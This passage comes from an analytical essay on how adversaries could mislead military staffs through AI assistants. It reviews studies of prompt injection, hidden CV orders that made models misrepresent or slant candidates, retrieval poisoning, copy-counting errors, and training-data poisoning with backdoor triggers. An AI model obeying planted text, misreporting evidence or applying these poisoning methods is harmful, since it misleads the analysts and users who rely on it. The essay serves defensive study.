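A few sentences of policy prevented most of the successful attacks and only slightly reduced ordinary performance. The Nemotron row is of particular interest because Nemotron is one of the models that Palantir says replaced Claude. However, its low rates are partly an artefact. Nemotron 3 Ultra finished only 61 per cent of the first set of tasks and 22 per cent of the second when nobody was attacking it, so it may have failed at the attacker's tasks just as it failed at the user's.

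A score of zero in 949 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 per cent, even if the attempts were independent. More important, all the attempts used the same message, and Reflection says that the results don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. It also commissioned Gray Swan, a security-testing company, to test Beam with an automated attacker that had up to 200 tries at each scenario. Few individual tries succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. This accumulation of small chances over many attempts also matters where a summary feeds a target list.

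Planted text can also backfire. In March 2026 staff at Cloudflare, a US company that hosts and protects websites, found a script on its service padded with thousands of lines, in several languages, assuring any AI that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which the team inserted similar notices into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models classify them over 18,400 calls. With 20 notices or fewer, the weakest model's detection rate fell from 90 to 67 per cent. With 1,000 notices, several models treated the large number of assurances as a sign of fraud, and where notices made up more than a quarter of the file, detection reached 99 per cent.

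Cloudflare also found that the notices worked best when they made up less than 1 per cent of the file, where detection fell to 53 per cent from an average of 67. File length may explain part of this drop, because a few notices make up a tiny fraction of only a long file, and the models missed long files anyway. With or without notices, they caught nearly everything under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 per cent of files over three megabytes. File size, a form of what Whaley calls dazzling, therefore reduced detection more than the notices did, which are a form of mimicry.

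One model's detection rate rose by 14 points when the notices were in Russian, and others were more suspicious of Chinese and Arabic than of English. A staff that regularly reads Russian posts might get many false alarms from such a model. Some of the stronger models also stopped answering in the required format when there were very many notices, which would leave an automated system with no verdict. The scripts are not intelligence reports, and the notices more often made false assurances than gave orders. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits.

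None of these tests shows how persuasive a steered summary would be. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) looked at that question by giving three invented CVs, one of them from a supermarket cashier applying for a data-science job, to two versions of Qwen 3 30B. One was a standard version and the other a reasoning version, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Without hidden text, both chose the best candidate. When the cashier's CV contained a simple hidden order to recommend him, both did. The standard version credited him with skills that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could have caught by reading it. The reasoning version invented no skills and argued that a native German speaker would fit in best at a company in Mannheim.

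The second kind of error is more worrying for an intelligence staff. An analyst who checks each fact in a summary against its source will find a false fact, but she may not notice that true facts have been arranged to give a slanted picture. Wirth then tried a more elaborate order, and the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by writing, in the recommendation letter, that it had "reframed" one of the cashier's weak points. The study was qualitative, covered one model family and reported no success rates, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

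*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well planted text can persuade buyers through their own assistant. GPT-5 advised simulated buyers, played by GPT-5 and five other models, while a supplier controlled only the text attached to its own product. The supplier knew nothing about the buyer. Its text gave the assistant general directions, and the assistant connected the product to what it knew about the buyer's needs. Buyers chose the supplier's product more often than when the text was neutral, by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments. The product's listed facts stayed true throughout. Simulated buyers may be easier to persuade than people, but the method would suit a deceiver who doesn't know what an enemy commander cares about, because an assistant with access to the commander's plans and priorities could tailor the message to him.

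### From these tests to a headquarters

No armed force appears to have published a test of planted instructions against an assistant that its own staff uses. Any estimate for military use extrapolates from tests on office tasks, logs, scripts and CVs, and it is hard to say even whether the military figure would be higher or lower.

The staff has some advantages over recruiters. Its analysts expect deception, which recruiters mostly don't. The operator can also add a policy like Reflection's with almost no effort, and probably would.

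Others favour the adversary. A state can spend far more on an attack than an academic team can. Most of the benchmarks also count an attack as successful only if it produces something easy to see, such as a forwarded code or an address in the text. A summary that leaves out one post about lorries would count as a success for the defender. The low rates in the Beam report therefore apply much more to an assistant that sends emails or moves money than to one that condenses reports.

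Delayed attacks are another gap in testing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack took to have an effect. None of the benchmarks covered attacks that unfold across several sessions, such as a planted document that enters an assistant's stored notes and affects an unrelated question weeks later. One person did the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the complete absence of such benchmarks is unlikely to be a matter of judgement. A military collection that keeps posts and captured files for years would be a natural place for delayed effects.

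### Defences and what each leaves open

Adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, has defeated many published defences. A low success rate for a fixed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works, and the defence still needs further testing.

The easiest defence is to tell the model which text is data. Reflection's policy does this, and David C mentions Microsoft's finding that marking the untrusted parts of a prompt makes injection harder. Both support the model's learned preference, but the model may still obey the planted sentence because it remains in the context window.

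A filter reads incoming text before the assistant does and removes whatever looks like an attack. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI adds that when an attack looks like an ordinary message containing a false claim, the filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

Filtering out planted instructions is harder in intelligence work than in an office, because captured material is full of real orders that soldiers send each other. A filter that removes commands from a seized phone could remove the messages the staff most wants to read, while a filter lenient enough to keep them would make a planted command easy to hide.

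Developers can also train the model to refuse planted orders, usually on thousands of labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests. This training is harder to check than it looks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defended models on harmless text by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On one exam, an ordinary Llama 3 model refused the second question 4 per cent of the time. After a published form of defence training called StruQ, it refused 90 per cent of the time. Most attacks in the training examples were near the end of the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to distrust text there.

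Li and colleagues found two more such shortcuts. Single words that are common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50 per cent, and accuracy fell by as much as 40 per cent on subjects that the training examples hadn't covered. The models were small and the tasks were exam questions, so the figures won't carry over directly. But a summariser that had learned the same shortcuts might skip the last few posts in its context window, or everything in an unfamiliar dialect, and the officer would see only a shorter summary, with no sign of what was left out.

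A newer approach checks which instructions the model intends to follow, instead of checking the text it reads. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes a reasoning model list, before answering, every instruction it intends to follow. Software then traces each listed instruction to its place in the prompt. If one comes from an untrusted document, the system either warns the user or blanks out the passage and starts again. In principle this avoids the captured-orders problem, because an order that the model merely reads doesn't trigger an alarm. On a set of web tasks, the success rate of attacks that adapted to the defence fell from 100 to 8.5 per cent for one model and from 72.6 to 10.9 per cent for another.

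Those remaining percentages are one gap. The method also needs the model to list its intentions faithfully, and Wirth cites earlier research in which models' stated reasoning left out what had actually driven the answer. Of the two responses, blanking out the passage gives a staff a clean summary, but a warning is more useful because an order planted in a local news site is itself intelligence about what the enemy wants hidden.

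Other designs limit what the model can do instead of making it harder to confuse. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model, which receives only the user's request, writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only fill in blanks in the plan. Ordinary software carries out the plan, checking where each value came from before it acts. David C also recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion, that when a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has read public posts could not then task a drone or file a report by itself.

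These designs offer the firmest protection available, but they protect only against unwanted actions. Kang and colleagues note that they do little against an attacker who doesn't want to redirect the system, such as one who wants to put misinformation in an email summary. OpenAI describes an attack as a combination of a source (a way in for the attacker's text) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands). For a summariser the sink is the summary, and blocking it would mean switching the assistant off. A staff could have the model summarise each post separately and use ordinary software to combine the results, so that an instruction in one post couldn't affect the summaries of the others. For twenty posts, that would take twenty calls to the model instead of one, and the model could no longer notice contradictions between posts.

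The last defence compares the text a person would see with the text the model receives. Wirth's hidden text worked because software extracted it from the file while the recruiter saw a blank margin. A program can render the page as a browser would, extract the text from the image, and flag anything that appears only in the file. For code, Cloudflare recommends a blunter measure, deleting all comments before the model sees it. Checks like these should catch the crudest attacks, but they will also flag harmless differences, since many web pages carry text for search engines or blind readers that never appears on screen. They also can't detect an instruction placed in the visible text of an article that no one on the staff opens.

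Keeping records helps with all of these. David C advises logging everything that goes into and out of the model, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may show up in the logs. The logs won't include failures an adversary made while rehearsing on his own copy of the model.

### Whether anyone expects a solution

Few people responsible for these systems claim that prompt injection is solved. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in October 2025, when the company released a browser with a built-in agent. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Around the same time, OpenAI said it expected to work on the problem for years. Because OpenAI has a product to sell, these admissions are more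 credible than a rival's criticism would be.

David C reaches a similar view from the government side. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, and became rare only after years of break-ins led to safer defaults. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, and warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it.

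Military opinion is more divided. Caspi says that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and that organisations should limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can reach. Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard and former Army cyber officer who uses Ask Sage, told Defense News that he was confident in the Army's defensive AI tools. He worried more about power plants and factories in poorer areas. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage and a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, said that his company had stopped all of the many attacks on it, though he could count only the attacks it had noticed.

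OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee, though perhaps not at a price every user would pay. The zeros in Reflection's table lend some support to that view. But Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, considers 99 per cent a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent.

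That standard suits an assistant that can send files out of the building, because one successful attack may be a disaster. It may be too strict for summaries. No staff has ever had human sources or translators who were right 99 times in 100, and commanders have managed by not relying on any one of them. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. A staff that uses the assistant to find posts worth reading could probably accept that risk, but it would be harder to accept where the summary is all that anyone reads.

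## Planted evidence that contains no instructions

Planted evidence, such as the false post that the lorries at the cold store carry flour, contains a claim but no instructions for the model. The model can translate the post correctly, repeat its content in the summary and link the line to its source, and the officer will still be misled about what the lorries carry.

Most defences against planted instructions don't help here. Reflection's policy is that a model should treat retrieved text as data and never as a source of orders, but a model that follows this policy will still use the flour post as data, which is what the enemy wants. A filter that searches for commands finds none. Software that lists the instructions a model intends to follow lists only the officer's question. Comparing the page a person sees with the text the model receives shows no difference, since the enemy doesn't mind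 people reading the claim too.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used false claims rather than instructions, partly because earlier studies had detected planted instructions with few errors. Models that ignore direct instructions may still be misled by a false account. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that a coherent cover story can mislead a model analysing hostile software.

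In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely presented him as a champion hot-dog eater among journalists, and some ordinary chatbots he tested repeated the claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that a search engine shows whose page a claim comes from, so a reader can discount a boast, while a chatbot only sometimes shows a link. He also mentions a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product in a category, cited a company's own blog ranking itself first in about 44 per cent of cases. That figure is second-hand, from an interview, but the study concerns the same weakness in a commercial setting.

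An accurate summary could still protect the officer. If it attributed the claim that the lorries carry flour to a single account opened last month, she would know how weak the evidence was. The harm comes when the summary omits the source and presents the claim as fact.

To influence the assistant's answer, a planted claim must first be retrieved by the search and placed in the model's context window. The model must then give it weight against the other material there. Zou and colleagues derived the same two requirements mathematically, and most research since then concerns one or the other.

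### Getting past the search

Most retrieval software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question too, and then measures how close each passage is to the question. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's list and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in p and adds up the products. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With two-number lists, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. The software ranks the passages by score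 and gives the model only the top few.

The formula ignores whether a passage is true, who wrote it and when. The adversary's passages only need to be closer to the question than the genuine ones, and how hard that is depends largely on how many genuine ones exist. Suppose the search returns twenty passages and the enemy has planted ten posts. In a large city, the planted posts compete with thousands of genuine posts about supply, and most may never reach the model. In a town with six genuine posts on the subject, all the planted posts reach the model and make up ten of the sixteen passages about the right place. The other four passages are about somewhere else, because the software returns twenty even when fewer are relevant.

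A front-line town is likely to have little coverage because reporters have left, the mobile network is down for part of the day, and residents are afraid to post. An occupying force that forbids photographs of its vehicles hides them and also leaves fewer search results to compete with its own account of them, which makes deception easier.

Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker may need only five planted texts per question. In a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, that was enough to make the system give the attacker's chosen false answer to 97 per cent of the questions in one standard set, and the general result was about 90 per cent. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the search software or the model. Rewording the question and screening for unnatural text were not enough to stop the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025)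 cut the number to one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

These results come from older models answering general-knowledge questions that had short answers and that the attacker had picked in advance. An enemy doesn't see what a staff types into its assistant but can guess much of it, since almost any staff operating near the town will ask what is in its warehouses. A staff can also narrow a search with dates, place names and its own sensor reports, which the test systems lacked. The 97 per cent figure shows that the size of a collection gives little protection, but it is therefore a poor estimate of how often a planted post would reach a commander.

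### What models find convincing

When passages in the context window disagree, the model has to handle the disagreement somehow. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, asked for a one-word answer, and counted how often its answer agreed with each paragraph.

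Pages closer in meaning to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. Editing a page to make it more obviously relevant raised its win rate substantially, even when the edit added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the page in a neutral tone, which people tend to find reassuring, had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. The researchers had removed web addresses and dates, so the models had only the text to judge by. The models date from 2023, but the result matters to a deceiver because closeness to the question helped a passage both to be retrieved by the search and to win once a model read it.

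In a later study, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, building or event, and attributed tables to invented sources. All 13 favoured a table with a source over one without. Taken together, the models ranked government bodies first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social-media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social-media accounts with more followers.

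The agencies and newspapers the models ranked were invented, so the models were reacting to names and numbers. Their ranking would often be right for an intelligence staff, but an adversary can give a website the name of a district registry and can buy followers. A state adversary also has real government bodies to publish through, and a model that trusts governments in general may trust the enemy's.

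How a claim enters the context window may also matter. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims swayed models far more often when they came from an apparently credible outside source than when they were the user's own belief, especially when they appeared as the official result of a lookup tool. Many assistants receive search results through a tool. The experiment didn't test whether a random post becomes more persuasive by arriving that way, but this would be worth testing before a staff relied on such a design.

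Prior knowledge gives models some protection. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models whether claims were true, with or without supporting news reports. One model, phi4, accepted 7 per cent of claims that contradicted established facts when it saw no supporting report, and 24 per cent after it saw three copies of a false report. Other claims were about invented people, so the models had nothing to check them against. With no report, the models accepted at most 1 per cent of the false claims about these people. A single report from an unknown outlet raised that to 93 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones.

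An intelligence question about last Tuesday is more like a question about an invented person than one about established fact. The model has little knowledge to check a report against, so it can't tell a true report from a false one by content alone. Where it does have relevant knowledge, that knowledge helps protect it from false reports but can also make it resist true ones. Metales and colleagues also tested true updates to established facts, and phi4 was about as reluctant to accept them as it was to accept false ones. A model whose training data described a barracks as abandoned might discount the first accurate report that soldiers had moved back in.

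A model's reported confidence also gives little warning. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Schuster and colleagues gave models the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, but most still picked a side in most cases. OLMo 2 32B gave that option an average probability of 0.2 per cent. These tests forced a choice between short answers, however, and an assistant that writes a paragraph can describe the disagreement. Whether it does probably depends on the staff's instructions.

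### Copies that look like confirmation

When several passages agree, the model's answer usually follows them. This is reasonable if the passages come from independent sources, but not if they are copies of each other. Metales and colleagues tested the difference with 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how many each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story |
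|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three reprints led the two small models to mostly accept a claim that they had mostly rejected. This didn't depend on forcing a choice. When the researchers allowed phi4 to answer "unsure", it moved from unsure to true as copies were added. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain the fall for phi4. Perhaps phi4 treats a long run of identical text as unusual, as it may have treated the repeated entries in the log experiment.

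Gemini 2.5 Pro was more careful. It gave little extra weight to identical copies, and it accepted none of them when a note said that the copies were one story. But it accepted the claim every time when three reports used different words, and a language model can easily produce different wording. The note also made it reject true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. If it had simply counted three reports as one, it would have accepted nearly two thirds of the false claims, as it would with a single report and no note. An enemy could exploit that reaction by spreading the accusation that true posts all come from one discredited source.

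Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about why repetition sways models. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from social media, and all 13 models switched to the social-media version. They switched almost as strongly when the same user supplied both tables. When the researchers instead listed two users above a single table, the models mostly kept to the government's answer. That suggests the repeated text, rather than the number of sources, caused the switch. In the test by Metales and colleagues, three copies affected Llama 3.2 when they came from three outlets but not when they came from one. The tasks and models differed, and no simple rule covers both results. An adversary who posts the same claim from several accounts both repeats the text and adds apparent sources, so the tactic could work under either explanation.

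Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but did not reliably restore the original ranking. Further training worked better, reducing the effect by up to 79 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models they tested.

A staff's own software can make a single document look like repeated evidence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave small open-weight models the same 160 words from one source, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text into four records increased its influence on the model's choice between two answers by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record had roughly the opposite effect. Indexing software routinely cuts long documents into passages, so a long planted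 article could count for more than a short honest post. The person who set the passage length may not have realized that it could affect how evidence is weighted.

Much of the copying between news outlets is innocent. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and linked 18.9 per cent to an article in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many of the matching articles were missing from their sample. Most of the links they labelled came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication. An adversary who gets one false statement into a news agency's report can therefore rely on newspapers to copy it, while networks such as Russia's Pravda sites republish their side's articles themselves. Software that removes near-copies before they reach the model reduces the effect, although rewording defeats the simpler versions.

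### What a report is worth

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It gives a way to calculate how much copied and planted evidence should change an officer's opinion. All the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the staff wants to know whether a building in the town is military. One in ten similar buildings is, so the prior probability is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the building is military, there is a 60 per cent chance that a resident will see soldiers there and post about it. If it isn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that a resident will make an honest mistake and post the same thing. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 20 = 3, so a post changes the odds to 3 to 9. The probability that the building is military is then 3 / (3 + 9) = 25 per cent.

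Now suppose three residents post, each having looked at the building independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Each post multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 27 to 9, and the probability is 27 / 36 = 75 per cent.

If the second and third posts are copies of the first, they give the officer no new evidence. The people who copied it would have done so whether or not the building was military, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent.

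Suppose that, before the officer sees any post, there is an even chance that the enemy has planted one calling the building military, and that this chance is the same whether or not the building is military. She is certain to see a planted post, and if there isn't one, she sees such a post only when a resident writes it. Her chance of seeing a post is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the building is military and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so seeing a post raises the probability that the building is military to only about 13 per cent.

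| What the officer has | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the building is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One honest report | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three independent honest reports | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Three copies of one honest report | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| One report that may be planted | 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 | 1.33 to 9 | about 13% |
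| Three reports that one enemy may have planted together | 0.608 / 0.504 ≈ 1.21 | 1.21 to 9 | about 12% |

If there is an even chance that an adversary would plant a post, the post loses more than half its value as evidence, because seeing it makes a plant more likely. A planted post always appears, while an honest one appears only 24 per cent of the time, averaged over military and civilian buildings. Once the officer has seen a post, the chance that it is a plant rises from 50 to about 81 per cent. If she had instead judged the chance to be even after seeing the post, the probability that the building is military would have been 17.5 per cent, halfway between the 10 per cent for a planted post and the 25 per cent for an honest one.

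The last row of the table assumes an even chance that one enemy runs all three accounts, and otherwise that they belong to three residents acting separately. Three residents would rarely all post about the same building, but an enemy planting the report would post it from all three accounts, so agreement mostly indicates planting. An officer with three such reports should therefore be slightly less confident than an officer with one.

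The example also assumes that the enemy plants his post whatever the building is used for. If he wants the staff to waste a strike, he may plant it only when the building is civilian. With the same even chance of planting, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the report is no evidence either way. If he planted a post about every civilian building, the report would be evidence that the building was civilian. The right ratio depends on what the enemy is trying to do, and a model reading the posts has no information about that unless somebody supplies it.

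A model that counts copies as confirmation treats the fourth row of the table like the third and gives 75 per cent when the evidence supports 25. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured this error exactly. They gave models six short reports from two sources, each report correct 65 per cent of the time, and asked for the probability that a statement was true. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how closely they depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate each correct answer.

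Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct weighting. When three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.70 independent reports, both models counted them as 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level. It counted three exact copies of a report as about 2.9 reports instead of one. In the example, that weight would raise the probability that the building is military to about 73 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's estimates stayed too close to the prior. The researchers had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna and left it on at a low setting for the other two. Someone summarising a million posts has reason to choose Haiku or Luna because they are faster and cheaper.

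Shao and colleagues also tested a remedy, telling the model to count each source only once. This made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. When three reports had the same source label but were in fact independent, the two strong models followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. A staff that adds such an instruction is assuming that most agreement among the reports it collects comes from copying, which may be reasonable on some subjects.

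Better models may get the arithmetic right, but the prompt in that experiment stated which reports depended on which. A staff's assistant may see five posts from five accounts, with nothing to show that one man wrote them all. Even the most accurate model would have to find out who copied whom, or be told. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same problem on a smaller scale. It rejected every copied claim when a note told it about the copying, but accepted every reworded claim when nothing did.

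### Whether analysts do better

People are also swayed by repetition. One form of this is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, whether or not it is true. Schuster and colleagues cite this research, including a 1992 study in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. Shao and colleagues refer to similar work on correlation neglect, which is treating related reports as independent, and on the illusion of consensus, in which many articles repeating one source look like wide agreement.

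Professions that depend on sources have rules against treating repetition as corroboration. Metales and colleagues point out that newsrooms requiring two sources for a story mean two independent sources, not just two publications. The rule is hard to follow. They cite a study of British national newspapers in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on news-agency copy or public-relations material.

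It is less clear whether an assistant makes the mistake more often than the analyst it helps. Schuster, Shao, Metales and their colleagues tested only models. The psychological research describes people in general, and a trained analyst who expects deception may do better, though perhaps not at the end of a twelve-hour shift with four hundred posts to read. A fair comparison would give the assistant and the analyst the same posts, including the hidden copies, and the same time limit, then ask each for a probability.

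Such a comparison would still leave out how the two work together. An analyst who reads five posts one after another may notice that they share an odd spelling or the same photograph. A summary hides both clues, so when she trusts a claim because several sources agree, she is relying on the model's count of those sources.

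## Seeding the data on which models are trained

Training-data poisoning means planting material so that a future model learns from it. Suppose the enemy wants assistants to describe the cold store as a flour warehouse. A post found by an assistant's search can lead it to give an officer that description, but she can open the post and judge it. If the developers of the next model collect the same claim from enough web pages, training may adjust the weights so that the model repeats the claim without retrieving a post.

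Text planted in training data takes effect late, because developers collect data months before they release a model, and a defence department then needs time to clear the model. It affects everyone who uses the model, possibly including the adversary's own staff. An assistant can link a line of its summary to a passage in its context window, but it ordinarily can't give the officer a source to inspect for a line that came from its weights.

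Poisoning training data is of little use to an adversary who needs a particular decision on a particular day. It suits slower aims, such as making a claim look like background knowledge, which may also lead a model to discount true reports that contradict the claim.

### From a web page to the weights

Developers gather web pages with automated crawlers, extract the text and filter out what looks repetitive or badly written. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted under somebody else's web page would survive this process. Of 181,857 pages sampled from a public web archive, 3.4 per cent had a comment system. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters, so a planted comment would survive on about 0.13 per cent of all pages. An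 attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to target roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated software.

The estimate comes from comments placed in stored copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites, so it leaves out some of the protection that live sites have against spam. It also covers only one published set of filters. Those filters discard pages that aren't in English, so they would remove a comment in the town's dialect whether a resident or the enemy had written it. Graf and colleagues expect less-used languages to be easier to fill with planted text, because less genuine text exists in them. A staff that wants a model for a regional language would have to rely on such data.

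Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train models on periodic copies of it. An edit made just before a copy is taken stays in the training data even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. Researchers estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's documents in this way, according to *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (Hershkovitz, 2026).

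### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest poisoning experiment up to that time, run by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

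Each planted document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. Security researchers call this hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor. In a second experiment, on an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data.

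Anthropic says that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Others have reported the result less carefully. ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, wrote that attackers need only post 250 documents online to put a backdoor into a model "of any size". The researchers tested models of up to 13 billion weights, and they placed the documents directly in the training data, which is the hardest step for an outsider. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study as showing that backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues state they did not test.

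The study also doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a belief about a place or a military unit. The trigger phrase presumably appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model learned about it almost entirely from the planted documents. A claim about a well-known port competes with everything else written about that port. A larger collection contains more of that competing text, so the number of planted documents needed would probably grow with the collection. There may be only a few pages about the cold store, so a false claim about it might need very little planted text, but the study didn't measure that either. A planted belief must also appear without a trigger in answers to questions the planter never saw.

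Making a model produce gibberish could itself have a military use. Anthropic mentions that someone might put a trigger on websites so that models fail when they retrieve those pages. In military doctrine this would be denial. The officer would see at once that her assistant had broken down and could read the posts herself.

### Planting a claim

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to a belief. They planted short texts favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of small models. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Afterwards they gave each model instruction training with no planted text. The table shows the shift towards the planted preference, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

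| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million weights, before instruction training | 65 million weights, after | 1.3 billion weights, before | 1.3 billion weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the larger model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. This shifted its preference by 11 points, and instruction training removed most of the shift. When the planted text looked most like ordinary prose, without question-and-answer labels, no measurable shift remained in the larger model even at the highest dose. Commercial models are far larger and go through much more training afterwards, but nobody can safely extend the trend to them from five small models.

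Some developers have another model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. The gibberish attack has the best evidence behind it, but it may therefore be easier to remove than planted claims.

A force that continues training an existing model on new text faces a different risk. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) fed models plausible false versions of facts during further training. Over 55 per cent of the answers flipped from true to false, with little effect on the models' general performance. But the false versions made up 50 to 100 per cent of the training material. An adversary could hardly reach that share of the text about a national capital, though it might for a village that only its side writes about.

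Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, on corrected versions of those posts, or on unrelated text. The original posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire offences of all kinds and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

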